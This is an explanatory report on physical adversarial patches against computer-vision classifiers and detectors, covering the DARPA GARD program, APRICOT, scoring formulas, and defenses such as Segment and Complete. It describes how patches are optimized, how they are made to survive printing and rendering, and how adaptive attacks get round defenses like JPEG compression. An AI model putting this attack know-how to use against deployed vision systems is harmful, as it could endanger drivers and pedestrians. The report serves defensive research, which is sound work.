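# Defending vision systems against physical adversarial patches: the DARPA GARD program

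## How a printed patch fools a vision system, and what DARPA asked for

An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually printed on paper or a sticker, that makes a computer-vision model err when it comes into the camera's view. It covers only one region of the scene, and its maker designs it by numerical optimization against one or more models. The patch is usually left in plain sight, where a person sees a garish square but still recognizes everything else. In February 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) solicited proposals for a four-year program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The program was to produce defenses against attacks on machine-learning models, and some of its tests had to take place in the physical world, where a patch is the obvious way to attack a vision model.

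A classifier gives one label, such as "banana", to a whole image. An object detector draws labeled boxes around the objects in an image and attaches a confidence score to each box. The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of images that get the right label. Scoring a detector takes more steps, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) sets out. The evaluator first compares each predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If the predicted box has the same size and shape as the true one but is shifted sideways by half its width, the IoU is one third. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the prediction counts as a false positive.

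Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how much confidence a box needs before it counts. Varying that cutoff traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 percent).

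### The toaster sticker

Most early attacks on image models changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped that constraint. Their attacker replaces one part of the image completely, using any colors, and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the change doesn't have to be hidden, the attacker can design the pattern without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle. Anyone can then download the pattern, print it and put it on a table.

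A pattern computed for one exact array of pixels tends to stop working once somebody photographs it from a new angle or in different light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this with a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which searches for a pattern that fools the classifier on average over many random rotations, scales, lighting conditions and amounts of camera noise. To test it, they 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized texture and took 100 photographs of it from varied viewpoints. The classifier labeled 82 percent of them "rifle". For a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", the attack succeeded in 59 percent of photographs.

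Brown and colleagues used a variant of EoT for their patch. They searched for the patch *p* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(p) = \underset{x,\,l,\,t}{\text{average}}\; \log P\big(c \,\big|\, A(p; x, l, t)\big)$$

Here *c* is the label the attacker wants, *x* is a randomly drawn training image, *t* is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size, and *l* is a location in the image. The operator *A* applies *t* to the patch and pastes it over *x* at *l*. Averaging over images keeps the patch from depending on any particular background.

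One step of the optimization works roughly as follows. The program draws some training photographs at random and picks a random position, angle and size for the patch in each. It pastes in the current patch and runs the photographs through the classifier, which stays fixed throughout and returns a probability of "toaster" for each one. Because pasting, rotating and scaling are all differentiable, the program can calculate how to change the color of each patch pixel slightly to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". It makes those small changes, limits the color values to the range an image can contain, and starts again with new photographs and positions.

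In the demonstration that made the method famous, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard image classifier, labeled the photo "banana" with 97 percent confidence. After they placed the printed sticker on the table, it labeled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

They made their systematic measurements digitally. They trained patches against five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and for each patch size pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images. According to the summary in *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a patch covering 10 percent of the image succeeded about 89 percent of the time when trained against a single model and about 95 percent when trained against all five. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, did far worse.

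The physical evidence was weaker, consisting of photographs and a video with no count of successes and failures. Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on a phone app whose model they had not trained it against, where it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They advised readers who wanted to print their own sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

### Why a small region is enough

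Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how classification works. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so training pushes the network toward the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected a detector to put a "toaster" box around the toaster patch and get the rest of the scene right. They were probably correct about that particular patch. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) notes that patches trained on classifiers usually fail on detectors, which propose and label many regions separately.

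In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) optimized a patch against an object detector and suppressed the detection of objects the patch did not touch. They attacked YOLOv3, a fast detector, with patches 80 to 120 pixels wide in images 416 pixels wide, covering at most about 8 percent of the area. Mean average precision (mAP) dropped from 55.4 to 13.8 percent at a very lenient confidence cutoff, and from 40.9 to 7.2 percent at the default cutoff for real-time use. A copy on ordinary printer paper also worked in front of a webcam, though it had less influence on objects farther away.

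In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) traced the success of patches against ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to its large receptive fields and the way it averages local features. The network computes a grid of these features, each of which amounts to a set of scores for the possible labels, and averages them into a final answer. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50 the field measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the network's usual 224-by-224 input, so a patch in one corner can influence most features, although its influence falls off steeply away from the center of the field. When Xiang and colleagues covered 3 percent of the pixels with a patch, the share of wrong local predictions on ImageNet rose from 59.9 to 84.4 percent, and the share of wrong final answers reached 99.9 percent.

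The second cause is that the network averages evidence across locations without limiting how strong the evidence from any one location can be, and the patches produced extremely large values for the wrong label. Suppose a network averages 49 local scores. At 48 locations "banana" scores 2 and "toaster" scores 0, while at the remaining one "toaster" scores 150 and "banana" scores 0. The average is just under 2 for "banana" and just over 3 for "toaster", so one location outweighs all the others. Some defenses find the patch and remove it, while others prove a bound on its effect.

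Vision transformers have a related weakness. A transformer splits the image into small squares and computes a "query" and a "key" for each. The closer one square's query is to another's key, the more the second square contributes to the processing of the first. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that a patch can move its own key toward the cluster of all the queries, so that most of the image's squares draw their information from the patch. Patches covering 0.5 percent of the image reduced the accuracy of transformer classifiers to as low as 0 percent, and the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, to below 3 percent. These figures assume a strong attacker, with full access to the model and a patch position fixed in advance. The paper also explained why earlier attacks had made transformers look more robust than they are. The training signal that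 reaches the patch through the attention weights is typically about 20 times weaker than the signal through the other route, so a standard optimizer mostly fails to exploit the weakness.

### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, as Lee and Kolter's patch does. A hallucination attack, which *NaturalAE* (2020) calls an "appearing attack", makes it report an object that is not there. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) distinguishes patches over the victim object, close to it and far from it, because each position implies a different attacker. Someone who wants to evade a camera can wear the patch, but someone who wants a car to miss a stranger on the road probably has to place it on a sign on the sidewalk. Hiding attacks still work. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lowered mAP across seven mainstream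 detectors.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "toaster", while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. Xiang and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are easier to launch and therefore harder to defend against.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a black-box attack on robots whose control model turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The attacker can only submit images and instructions and see the predicted actions.

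The most important distinction in judging defenses is between ordinary and adaptive attacks. An ordinary attack targets the model as if it had no defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense. For example, Local Gradient Smoothing, an early patch defense, smooths suspicious regions of the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that an attacker can get around it by adding a term to the objective that rewards smooth patches. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses of various kinds, even though the developers of those defenses had attempted adaptive evaluations themselves.

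### The GARD solicitation

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduced the program with an example in which alterations to a stop sign led a self-driving car's model to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA said existing defenses protected against the specific attacks they were designed for but failed against others. Its formal call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), numbered HR001119S0026 and dated February 12, 2019, set three objectives: a theoretical foundation for defensible AI, general defense algorithms, and an evaluation framework built on realistic scenarios.

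DARPA planned the program in three phases over 48 months. Phase 1 would spend 12 months on single sensors. Phase 2 would add multiple sensors over the next 18 months. Phase 3, also 18 months, would add mixed sensor types and defenses that adapt or actively gather data. Every team working on defenses had to handle still images and either audio or video. Another team would build the testbed, and no organization could do both. The program's products included the Armory testbed and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches. DARPA released both to the public (DARPA, 2021).

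DARPA called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems" because they nullify defenses that apply only to inputs already in the system. For example, checking an image file for tampering would not detect that a street sign had been altered before it was photographed. The agency therefore required at least one physical-world evaluation scenario in each phase. The others could be digital or simulate the real world.

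DARPA limited GARD's scope, and some of the limits affect how the results should be interpreted. It excluded military and other government systems, along with military datasets, because it meant GARD as basic research. It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, though it accepted detection as a useful part of a larger defense. And the program was to use only published attacks. Defense teams could not invent new ones; the testbed team would add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios. Taken strictly, that rule conflicts with the lesson about adaptive attacks, since the attack that breaks a new defense has often not been published yet. In practice, the evaluators went further than the rule might suggest. Armory's *Scenarios* lists adaptive attacks among the tests for its patch problems.

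### How DARPA proposed to keep score

The two main scores combine four measurements of accuracy. *N* is the accuracy with no attack and no defense. *P* is the accuracy under attack without a defense, *M* the accuracy under attack with the new defense, and *B* the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense. From these DARPA defined the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

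$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that a defense restores. DIBD is the accuracy it restores divided by the accuracy a baseline defense restores. For example, a classifier might be right on 80 percent of clean images and 20 percent under attack, a loss of 60 points. If a new defense brings it back to 65 percent, it restores 45 points, so DFOM = 45/60 = 0.75. If the baseline brings it back to 35 percent, it restores 15 points, so DIBD = 45/15 = 3.

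Both numbers are only as reliable as the attack used to measure *M*. If an adaptive attack later lowers the defended accuracy from 65 to 30 percent and the other three values stay the same, DFOM falls to 0.17 and DIBD to 0.67. Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on clean images, so a defense could score well while reducing that accuracy.

DIBD has another problem when the baseline defense is poor. In one Armory scenario for labeling overhead images, the undefended classifier kept 23 percent accuracy under a patch attack, and the baseline defense, JPEG compression, lowered that to 21 percent. The denominator *B* − *P* is then negative, so any defense that helps has a negative DIBD.

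DARPA's goals for still images rose steeply:

| Phase | DFOM above | DIBD above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

In the example above, the Phase 3 goal would mean more than 77 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 80 percent without an attack. For sound and video, the DFOM goals were the same, but the final DIBD goal was 100. DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's, so it can exceed 100 only if the baseline restores less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy, or if the defended model under attack is more accurate than the undefended model on clean data.

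DARPA recognized that scores would vary with the sample of inputs and asked teams to report them as distributions, such as histograms. It wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile of resulting values" for a given attack. This wording is ambiguous. It most plausibly means that a defense had to reach the goal on 90 percent of random samples, but read literally, it would require only the best tenth of samples to reach the goal, which is a much weaker demand. The agency also wanted to know how much computation, training and energy each defense required, and it warned that a method could exceed its goal and still require too many resources to be practical.

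## How patches were tested: photographs, green screens and simulated streets

Before 2019, researchers who printed a patch usually tested it themselves, in a setting they controlled. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, used volunteers instead. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs that 20 volunteers took with their cell phones in the summer of 2019. DARPA lists the dataset among GARD's products, although the photographs predate the program's planned start that December.

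The MITRE team made 60 patches, a round one and a square one for each combination of ten object classes and three detectors. The classes, such as apple, clock, suitcase and person, come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO. Every patch was a hallucination attack, meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on a road that a self-driving car mistakes for another car, causing it to brake or swerve for no apparent reason.

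The researchers produced the patches by adapting ShapeShifter, an earlier attack on stop-sign detection. They dropped its restriction to the shape and colors of a stop sign and used EoT to optimize each pattern over every rotation and a wide range of sizes. They printed the patches 10 inches across on matte cardstock. Each volunteer received three random patches and photographed them in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The patch generally fills about 2 percent of the picture, and the card is not flat in about a quarter of the photographs.

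### Fooling events

Braunegg and colleagues scored the attacks by counting "fooling events". A predicted box counts as one if its confidence is above 0.30, its overlap (IoU) with the true box around the patch is at least 0.10, and it is no more than twice the size of that box. The overlap threshold is low so that the swarms of small boxes some patches produce still count. The size limit excludes boxes around real objects behind the patch, such as a bench it is lying on. The targeted rate counts only boxes with the label the attacker wanted, while the untargeted rate counts boxes with any label. Each rate is the share of patches that produced at least one such event.

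The team also pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images for comparison. The table gives the white-box results, which come from testing each detector on the patches designed against it.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
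| RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Patches mostly worked poorly on detectors other than the ones they were made for. The patches made for Faster R-CNN did best in digital tests, producing the target label on RetinaNet in 37 percent of images, but that rate was only 5 percent in photographs.

The digital patches in the table took up 5 to 25 percent of the image, far more than the photographed ones, and larger patches worked better, so the gap between the two sets of results cannot be attributed to printing and photographing alone. Of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 showed the patch at less than 10 percent of the image. Among patches below that size, the targeted rate on Faster R-CNN was 0.07 digitally and 0.15 in photographs, so there is no sign that printing and photographing weakened the targeted attack. The untargeted rate fell from 0.80 to 0.41, but some of that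 drop may also come from size, since a photographed patch at 2 percent of the image is still smaller than a digital one at 5 percent. In the other 11 photographs, where the patch was larger, the detector reported the target every time, though 11 photographs are too few to establish a rate.

The untargeted rates may also overstate the effect of the optimized pattern. The detectors often labeled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that some of the boxes were mostly reactions to a bright square or disc. The fooling rate doesn't subtract the boxes produced by a control, such as an ordinary printed disc of the same size, so it's unclear how many there were.

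### Green screens in place of paper

A fixed set of photographs cannot test a defense against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defense. MITRE optimized its patches against three undefended detectors, so an adaptive test would require someone to design, print and photograph new patches for each defense. The existing photographs only show whether a defense works against the existing patches. Armory's documentation treats APRICOT as a set of precomputed attacks and strongly recommends that teams build on one of the three attacked architectures to keep the test as close to white-box as possible.

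Dynamic APRICOT avoided this problem by using green screens. Its photographers placed a blank green shape in the scene where the patch would go and recorded the natural lighting. Software can then insert any pattern into the green area and adjust its colors to the light, so an evaluator can compute a new patch for every defense without printing anything. The dataset contains more than 1,000 images of 15 scenes, each photographed with three screen shapes at three distances, three heights and three camera angles.

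Armory's baseline attacks on this set were targeted. Masked PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels inside the green area to make the chosen label more likely, succeeded in 99 percent of 100 images, both with and without JPEG compression as a defense. Robust DPatch, an attack modeled on Lee and Kolter's, succeeded in 56 percent of images without compression and 61 percent with it. These rates are far above the 17 percent that Faster R-CNN patches achieved in the original photographs, partly because the attacker could now tailor the patch to each image. The rates may also be higher because the patch was never printed or photographed, and the recorded lighting only approximates how those steps change its colors.

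### Simulated streets

The evaluators later moved to CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and placed green screens in its streets. The simulator supplies exact labels for every vehicle and pedestrian, as well as depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. The depth data suited GARD's second phase, which called for multiple sensors.

The attacks here were untargeted, and the scoring separates the ways a detector can fail. The disappearance rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses, and hallucinations are counted per image. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists these results for undefended detectors under an attack labeled Adversarial Patch, with 20 images in each test:

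| View and sensors | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | False detections per image, clean | False detections per image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, color | 0.79 | 0.38 | 4.1 | 42.6 |
| Street, color and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 22.6 |
| Overhead, color | 0.65 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 56.1 |
| Overhead, color and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 | 2.9 | 29.5 |

The street rows come from test images and the overhead rows from development images. In the overhead color test, the patch caused many false detections and also hid most of the real objects, raising the disappearance rate from 0.29 to 0.80.

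Depth data seemed to offer strong protection in early tests but not in later ones. In tests from January 2022, the attacker could change only the color channels. A medium-sized patch cut the color detector's mAP from 0.48 to 0.24, but the detector that also received depth fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. In the later tests in the table, the attacker could also change the depth readings by up to 3 meters. At street level, the color detector then lost 0.41 mAP and the detector with depth lost 0.40, though the detector with depth still scored higher before and after the attack. The images and the attack algorithm had also changed, so the altered depth readings may not fully explain the difference. It is also hard to see how a flat poster could change depth readings by 3 meters. But in an overhead test of 15 images with a limit of 3 centimeters, which a thick board could produce, mAP still fell from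 0.58 to 0.19.

Another Armory scenario used a classifier that combined optical and radar satellite images to identify local climate zones. The second sensor gave no protection. A patch covering 5 percent of the image area in only one sensor's data, whether optical or radar, reduced accuracy from 58.3 percent to zero on 1,000 images.

JPEG compression, the baseline defense, helped little on the simulated streets. For the detectors that used depth, it raised mAP under attack from 0.50 to 0.57 at street level and from 0.14 to 0.16 overhead. With mAP in place of accuracy, DARPA's formula gives DFOM scores of about 0.18 and 0.04, both below even the Phase 1 goal of 0.3. Armory has no defended results for the color-only detectors under this attack, because the attack needs gradients and Armory's JPEG code was not fully differentiable. Video compression did not help an object tracker that followed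 pedestrians through 20 simulated clips. One constant patch reduced the average overlap between the predicted and true positions from 0.59 to 0.18, and the overlap was still 0.18 with compression.

The CARLA detection tests used between 10 and 31 images each, so a difference of a few hundredths between two defenses could easily be due to which images the evaluators picked. A drop from 0.65 to 0.05 is too large to be explained that way.

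### Optimizing through the renderer

Pasting a patch into a finished image leaves out much of what happens to a real patch. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The team, mostly at Intel and partly funded through GARD, worked with the 20 scenes from the program's seventh evaluation, which had scored only digitally composited patches. They rebuilt each scene in CARLA because the released images lacked some of the data needed to render them again. They then placed the patch in the simulated world as an object, so the graphics engine rendered it together with the weather, lighting and nearby objects.

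The difficulty is that this engine is not differentiable, so the attacker cannot calculate how a change in one patch pixel affects the final image. Xu and colleagues used a trick called a straight-through estimator:

$$g(\delta) = r(\delta) + \text{sg}\big[\,c(\delta) - r(\delta)\,\big]$$

Here *δ* is the change to the patch, *c*(*δ*) is the image the engine draws, and *r*(*δ*) is a crude version that only warps the flat patch into the right perspective. The function sg, for "stop gradient", makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives. The two copies of *r* cancel in value, so the detector receives the engine's real output, but the derivatives come only from the simple warp. Each step renders the scene, measures the detector's error, and adjusts the patch as if the warp had produced the image. The approximation works because brightening a patch pixel also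 brightens the matching spot in the rendered image, though not necessarily by the same amount.

With a harmless painting on the screen, Armory's Faster R-CNN had an AP50 (average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5) of 43.29 percent. A patch optimized by compositing, with no limit on its colors, lowered this only to 38.73 percent once the simulator rendered it. The same attack, optimized through the renderer instead, lowered it to zero. Xu and colleagues then limited the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each color channel, so that the painting looked untouched, and AP50 still fell to 4.22 percent. With a limit of 2 levels, it fell to 33.20 percent, still lower than with the unlimited composited patch.

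GARD's tests with composited attacks probably overstate how well those particular patches would work in a rendered street, but they understate what an attacker could do by optimizing through the imaging process. However, such an attacker would need white-box access to the detector and a way to re-render the exact scene at every step. Xu and colleagues did not combine their method with EoT, so a patch tuned to one view may fail when the camera moves or the light changes.

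The researchers tested the estimator on six printed pictures, using an office laser printer and a phone. They altered each whole picture too slightly to see, and printed and photographed a new version after each step of the attack. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, the classifier still recognized three of the six pictures when the attack ignored the printer and camera, and none when the attack took them into account.

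### Vehicles seen from above

Two 2026 studies examined how well digital patch attacks carry over to the physical world when cameras look down at vehicles. In one, Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the attacker puts a patch on the roof of a car or patches on the ground around it. In digital tests, the ground patches reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5 percent on average and the roof patch by 72.6 percent. With printed patches and cameras 40 to 60 meters up, the roof patch worked better. On a side street, confidence was 20 to 34 percent of its normal level with the roof patch, compared with 43 and 75 percent in the two tests of the ground patches. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, whereas ground patches depend on exact placement. Their caption credits the physical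 results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these may not be new measurements.

The digital ranking also depends on which score is used. By mAP, the roof patch was slightly more damaging, lowering the score from 56.2 to 6.0 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the ground patches. A random, unoptimized patch on the roof already lowered mAP to 20.0 percent, so most of the roof patch's damage came from covering the car.

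Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stress the need for such controls in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. In their simulated tests on detectors, a control decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the attack's apparent success. They restricted their patches to colors that a particular printer could reproduce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colors. They stuck the printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. The attack never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs taken at distances equivalent to the simulated altitudes.

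Zero successes in 21 pairs is compatible with the 12.1 percent success rate found in simulation. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 21 independent trials is (1 − *p*)²¹. This falls to 5 percent at *p* = 0.133, so the experiment only shows that the rate is probably below 13.3 percent. The 21 pairs also came from just seven poses, so they carry less information than 21 independent trials would. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that they have not established a gap between simulation and reality, and estimate that it would take on the order of 100 pairs to resolve a rate this low.

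### From a wrong prediction to a wrong turn

A detector's error matters only if it changes how the vehicle moves. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in complete driving agents from a public CARLA competition. Besides a machine-learning model, such an agent may contain GPS-based rules and a controller that turns the model's planned path into steering and throttle commands. In two of the three agents tested, TCP and NEAT, one rule overrides the model if its planned path points too far away from the next GPS target.

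The attacker knew the model's weights but nothing about the other parts, and could place one patch in the scene. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, and the car never finished its route. On TCP, where the team ran each condition three times, a patch of random noise failed every time, and so did an optimized patch made without correcting for lighting and color. The attack was easier in simulation than it would be on a real street, because the team had switched off lighting effects on the patch after finding that daylight bleached its colors.

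Steering attacks failed because the GPS rules and the controller kept the car in its lane, even though the patches bent the model's planned path. The car stayed in its lane even when the team manually replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve. A patch pushed TCP out of its lane only after the team disabled TCP's rules. The patch failed against NEAT even with the rules disabled, probably because of the controller. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations on the competition's routes in one simulated town.

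This is good evidence that testing the model alone can exaggerate the danger, at least for steering. But it covers two locations in one town, and the attacker did not try to exploit the rules. Earlier research also found that the rules can cause driving errors when nobody is attacking.

### After GARD

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, said DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI technology through the Defense Department. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", but the article gives no scores to compare with the program's targets.

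DARPA's next program in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), started from doubt about whether these attacks work outside controlled tests. DARPA's web page *SABER* states that researchers have typically tested such attacks in simulation or under close control, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. While GARD concentrated on defense and excluded military systems, SABER is meant to build a red team to attack autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with repeated exercises in battlefield conditions. AFCEA, a military communications association, outlines a plan that begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises,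 including tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

The red team may use methods other than patches, and may combine patches with conventional hacking. One prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, since the ground vehicle carries color cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder) and the drone carries color and thermal cameras. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team "will need to consider effects on multiple sensors".

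BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER's exercises.

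## Defenses that find the patch and remove it

Patches that still work when printed and photographed at an angle tend to have strong colors and busy textures, which might also make them easy for software to find. Braunegg and colleagues tested this idea on the APRICOT photographs and also measured how often the patches fooled detectors.

APRICOT has no training set, so the researchers made one by pasting patches onto COCO images at random positions, sizes and angles. They trained one copy of Faster R-CNN to find adversarial patches and another, as a control, to find patches of plain Gaussian noise. Both copies also learned to find COCO's ordinary objects. On APRICOT's 873 test photographs, the copy trained on adversarial patches found the printed patches with an average precision of 0.943 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The copy trained on noise reached 0.936, although its training images contained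 no adversarial patterns. Both had evidently learned to recognize bright, busy shapes, and most of the confident false alarms were colorful, highly textured objects.

The pattern on the training patches mattered more when the detector learned to find only patches. Average precision was 0.739 after training on adversarial patches and 0.478 after training on noise. Braunegg and colleagues think that also learning ordinary objects reduces false alarms, which would explain why it helped both versions of the detector and nearly closed the gap between them.

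The team also tried a method that needs no examples of patches. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on small windows of normal photographs, and flagged any window that it rebuilt badly. This separated patches from most backgrounds, but it also flagged foliage.

Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew the flagging model could probably evade it, for instance by using a patch with colors and textures similar to those of natural scenes. Xu and colleagues' faint patches, which left a painting looking untouched, are more direct evidence that a working patch doesn't have to be conspicuous.

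### Segment and Complete

A car that detects a patch in an image still needs to locate the pedestrians. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes software that blacks out the patch and passes the rest of the image to an ordinary object detector, which needs no retraining. The team worked at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland with GARD funding.

The software starts with a segmenter, a small network that marks each pixel as patch or not patch. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 images containing patches they had optimized to fool the object detector. But an attacker who knows about the defense will also try to fool the segmenter.

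A method called self-adversarial training prepares the segmenter for patches designed to fool it. The method puts a patch at a random place in an image and adjusts its pixels over 200 steps to make the segmenter's output as wrong as possible. It then updates the segmenter to mark that patch correctly, while also training it on clean images. Nobody has to label anything, because the patch's location is already known. This stage doesn't use the object detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

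The last step, shape completion, repairs an incomplete mask by assuming that the patch is a square. Let *M* be the set of true patch pixels and *M̂* the set that the segmenter marks. Shape completion is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, M)}{|M|} \le \gamma$$

where *d* counts the pixels on which the two sets disagree, |*M*| is the number of pixels in the patch, and *γ* is a tolerance. The proof is short. The program blacks out every square of a permitted size that is within the tolerance of the segmenter's mask. If the condition holds, the true patch is one of those squares.

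For example, a 100×100 patch has 10,000 pixels. If the segmenter misses 600 and wrongly marks 300 elsewhere, the error is 900 pixels, or 9 percent. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the program covers the entire patch, possibly along with some of its surroundings.

In practice, the program starts with a tolerance of 10 percent and, if no square qualifies, raises it to 37 percent, then 56 percent, and so on until it finds a square or the search ends without one. The guarantee therefore holds only if the segmenter's error is within the tolerance at which the search stops, and a wrong square could end the search too early. The patch must also be a square of one of the listed sizes. Above all, the guarantee depends on the segmenter's accuracy on each image, so unlike proofs that cover every patch of a given size, it doesn't rule out a patch that pushes the segmenter's error past the limit.

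Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on COCO with 100×100-pixel patches and an attacker who knew the defense. With no defense, mAP was 14.4 percent. The basic segmenter raised it to 18.7, self-adversarial training to 40.5, and shape completion to 44.0. On xView, a dataset of overhead images, shape completion contributed more than self-adversarial training did, raising mAP from 15.4 to 22.1.

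### Why the adaptive test decides

The full COCO results for this patch size, in percent mAP, show how much depends on the attacker's knowledge:

| Defense | No attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker adapts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
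| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail in an image, and patches optimized without it apparently depend on some of that detail. An attacker can easily get around this with a shortcut like the one Xu and colleagues used on the graphics engine, calculating the changes to the patch as if compression had left the image alone. The resulting patch survives compression and lowers JPEG's DFOM, the share of the loss that a defense restores, from 0.66 to 0.10. Someone who ran only the ordinary test would conclude that JPEG compression comes close to GARD's Phase 2 goal of 0.7. For security, the adaptive figure is the relevant one, because an attacker can download the same public code as everybody else.

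Adversarial training trains the detector itself on attacked images, so there is no separate component for an attacker to ignore and the score is the same in both columns. Here it restored little of the lost mAP and lowered the score on clean images by almost 9 points.

With mAP in place of accuracy, the adaptive results for Segment and Complete give

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{44.0-14.4}{49.0-14.4} \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{44.0-14.4}{18.6-14.4} \approx 7.0$$

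where DIBD compares the gain with that of adversarial training. GARD's Phase 3 goals were 0.95 and 3, so the defense would miss one and easily pass the other. The comparison is loose, though, because Liu and colleagues measured mAP under their own attacks on 1,000 images, and averaged three rounds with different patch positions instead of reporting a distribution.

The DIBD figure is especially sensitive to small changes in its denominator, which is only 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues stopped adversarial training after ten passes through the data because of the computation required, and they acknowledge that longer training might have improved the result. If the adversarially trained model had reached 25 percent mAP, DIBD would have been 2.8, below the Phase 3 goal.

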